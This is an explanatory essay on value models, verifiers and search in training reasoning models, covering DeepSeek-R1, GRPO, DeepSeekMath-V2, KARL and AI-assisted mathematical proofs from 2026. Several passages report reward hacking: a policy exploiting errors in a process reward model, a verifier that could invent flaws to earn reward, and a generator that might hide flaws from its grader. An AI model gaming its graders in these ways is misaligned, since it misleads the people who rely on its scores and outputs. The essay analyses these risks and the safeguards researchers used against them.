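*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model to reason, and two approaches it tried and dropped.

One was Monte Carlo tree search. They prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, used a pre-trained value model to guide the search for answers, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results, repeating the cycle much as AlphaMath does. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so they capped the number of extensions per state, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving the policy.

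The other approach used PRMs. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct, since automatic labels could be poor and human labels didn't scale. A policy trained against a PRM also learned to exploit its errors, and retraining the PRM took more compute.

These are mainly failures of training, not of search on new problems. The same researchers write that a PRM is good at re-ranking answers and can help guide a search, and that tree search can improve answers when it has a pre-trained value model. They give no accuracy figures for either failure, and caution that other teams might succeed. AlphaMath's cycle worked for three rounds, though on a much smaller model and a narrower set of problems. DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence that the cycle is hard to scale up, but weak evidence about how well a value signal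 would guide a finished model.

### Training without a critic

DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) instead of PPO. The policy wrote a group of 16 answers to each problem. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so no network has to score unfinished text.

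DeepSeek's researchers say they dropped the critic because it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it has to predict the final reward from a partial response. That prediction is difficult when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

One of their tests suggests that the critic's predictions were a weak point. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on the critic's later predictions instead of the actual outcome. At the usual value of 0.95, the outcome has a direct weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at this value when training a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, but it came close to GRPO at $\lambda=1$, where the critic's later predictions drop out of the calculation.

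Revision also brings the values of competing states closer together. In the sum problem, a policy that rechecks its counts might succeed 95% of the time from A1 and 90% from A2, despite A2's miscount. Separating those values by two standard errors would take about 220 rollouts from each state, and a search would gain little from choosing correctly between them. Wang and colleagues still predicted value from long reasoning well enough to beat a plain vote, but their gain was much smaller with the largest policy they tested.

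Critic-free training has spread widely. *KARL* (2026), which describes a search agent from Databricks AI Research, notes that most existing work relies on reinforcement learning that updates the policy on fresh samples, especially GRPO. GRPO trains no critic, so developers who use it have none to guide a search. They would have to train a value model separately or restore a value signal during training, as RL<sup>V</sup> does.

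### Checking inside one chain of reasoning

DeepSeek instead let the model correct itself as it wrote. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for right answers and the required format. Its accuracy on single attempts at AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer and increasingly contained checks and changes of approach, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one example, the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and started again from the first line.

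A model can assess its own steps without producing an explicit score. Suppose it writes "There are 34 multiples of 3" and then "Wait, 34 × 3 is 102." It has judged a step and gone back without a scoring prompt or a search program. Rewarding right answers makes such checks more likely if they tend to lead to right answers. But the judgment appears only in the choice of the next words, so a search program has no number for comparing two states. The probability of "wait" would be a doubtful substitute for that number, because a model may also recheck correct steps.

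A single chain of reasoning doesn't select the highest of many noisy scores, so it avoids the form of the winner's curse that harms wide searches. But errors that the model's own checks miss stay in the solution. A majority vote among 16 solutions raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%, so combining separate attempts corrected some of these errors.

It isn't clear how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Kambhampati, who worked on the GPT-4 planning studies, suggests that the base model may already have had the right answer among its 15 or so most likely guesses, and that training moved it to the top. The base model's training data may also have included text from other companies' models. DeepSeek's researchers partly addressed that concern by applying similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which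 came out before the first reasoning model. The resulting model outperformed both the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B and GPT-4o. However, the researchers' early attempts with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer.

### A model that learned to grade its own proofs

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't help with proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on such rewards often accept proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked their own proof-writing model to write a proof and analyse it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws, so they trained it to grade its own proofs.

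They first trained the verifier. Mathematicians graded proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to write an analysis followed by a grade, and received more reward the closer its grade was to the mathematicians'.

The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade and inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore graded the analyses too, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. Including its score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so it may partly reflect the verifier learning to get high scores from the meta-verifier rather than writing better analyses.

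Finally, they trained the generator, the model that writes proofs, to follow each proof with an analysis and a grade of its own. If the response has the right format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own grade and $m$ is the meta-verification score for its analysis. If the generator calls a fatally flawed proof perfect, it earns nothing. If it identifies the flaws accurately, it earns up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate analysis earns 1, so honesty pays, but a correct proof pays much more.

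The generator can't raise this reward by grading itself leniently, since its grade has to match the verifier's. It could still learn to write proofs with flaws that the verifier misses. To reduce that risk, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new, hard-to-grade proofs. They labelled these by running many analyses of each proof and using meta-verification to confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds this process replaced human graders entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

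During training, the separate verifier graded the proofs and reviewed the self-analyses. It had its own weights but was closely related to the generator. In each round, the generator started as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model trained to both write and grade proofs. On new problems, the final generator writes, grades and revises proofs without the separate verifier.

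In the simpler of two revision loops, the generator rereads its proof and analysis and tries again until it gives itself full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average quality rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. The proofs the generator graded highest were also much better than average. The final verifier measured quality in this test, so any errors that both it and the generator tend to miss would have gone unnoticed.

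The larger loop is a search over complete proofs:

1. The generator writes 64 proofs and analyses each of them 64 times.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report flaws.
3. The generator writes a revised proof for every pair, which makes 512 new proofs.
4. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until one proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

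If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, one cycle takes nearly 33,000 analyses. Human experts graded the final proofs from this loop, so its results are much stronger evidence. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

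These results show that a large model's own trained judgment can guide a long and difficult search. Shao and colleagues don't report the same loop with the separate verifier as the grader, so it's unclear how much accuracy, if any, the model lost by doing without it. They also don't compare their loop with one that uses the same amount of compute but picks proofs at random. Because the loop grades and revises whole proofs, the results provide little evidence about scoring unfinished ones.

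### A small value model for a search agent

KARL answers questions by sending a series of queries to a document collection. Its developers tested value-guided search on a version of the agent trained for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires finding one person or thing that fits several clues. At each step, the agent writes two candidates, such as two queries, and a separate value model with four billion parameters chooses between them. The value model was trained on the agent's past attempts and learned to predict, after every token the agent wrote, whether the attempt would succeed. The program runs the whole search several times and chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the value model's predictions.

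With 17 searches per question, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.4% on 230 questions. Part of that gain comes from combining 17 answers, which would probably help even without steering. The developers found that the weighted vote did better than a plain vote among the same answers, so the value model helped judge finished attempts. But the value model had already steered all those attempts, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the steering added.

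Another method tested with KARL, *parallel thinking*, did about as well without a value model. The agent makes several independent attempts, reads their answers and writes a final one. With 20 attempts, this raised a different version of KARL from 58.5% to 69.5% on the same questions, a gain of 11.0 points compared with 10.8 for value-guided search. The two versions were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Value-guided search also generates every step twice, so 17 searches produce roughly as much text as 34 ordinary attempts.

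The way the developers trained the agent is closely related to the theory of log-ratio scores. For each question $x$, the training pushes the log-ratio of a whole attempt $y$ towards its reward minus a soft value:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \approx r(x,y)-\hat V(x),\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts at the question, eight in KARL's training data. If two of the eight succeed and $\beta=1$, the soft value is 0.36, so the targets are +0.64 for the successes and −0.36 for the failures. In practice the developers used a different $\beta$ in each equation, so the theory holds only approximately.

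The agent's log-ratio should therefore carry information about success, because the developers trained it to do so. They nevertheless trained a separate value model to guide the search. The log-ratio might not have guided it well. Gao and colleagues argue that training on whole attempts determines only the total score, not how it is divided among the steps.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematicians and AI companies used language models to settle several famous problems in 2026. The published accounts give far more detail about the final checks than about how anyone judged partial arguments.

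In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomial functions, with help from the company's model Claude Fable 5. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Scientific American traced the approach, known as forcing, to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but this attribution doesn't explain how the system chose between partial arguments.

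In Anthropic's account of an August result on the Riemann zeta function, Claude at first doubted its own finding and recommended that a number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work. Claude and another employee also wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof, and it passed. Claude's initial doubt was misplaced, but a single case can't show how reliable such self-assessments are or whether they steered the work.

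The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude and released on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search himself, first in a simpler mathematical setting and then in one that might let him combine two ideas. He also says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. So a human expert made at least some of the judgments about which partial ideas to pursue. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between these months of guided work and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Working from one prompt limits what a person can contribute along the way, but it doesn't show what kind of internal search the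 model used, if any.

Volunteers carried out the final, public check on the Riemann proof and certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several programs checked the proof itself. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

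A strict final check also makes it harder to judge the quality of the guidance from a success. If a program can recognise a correct proof, a poor value signal wastes computation and may cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make a false proof pass. Lean can't supply a value signal itself, because it checks whether the steps of an unfinished proof are valid, not whether they are likely to lead to a complete one.
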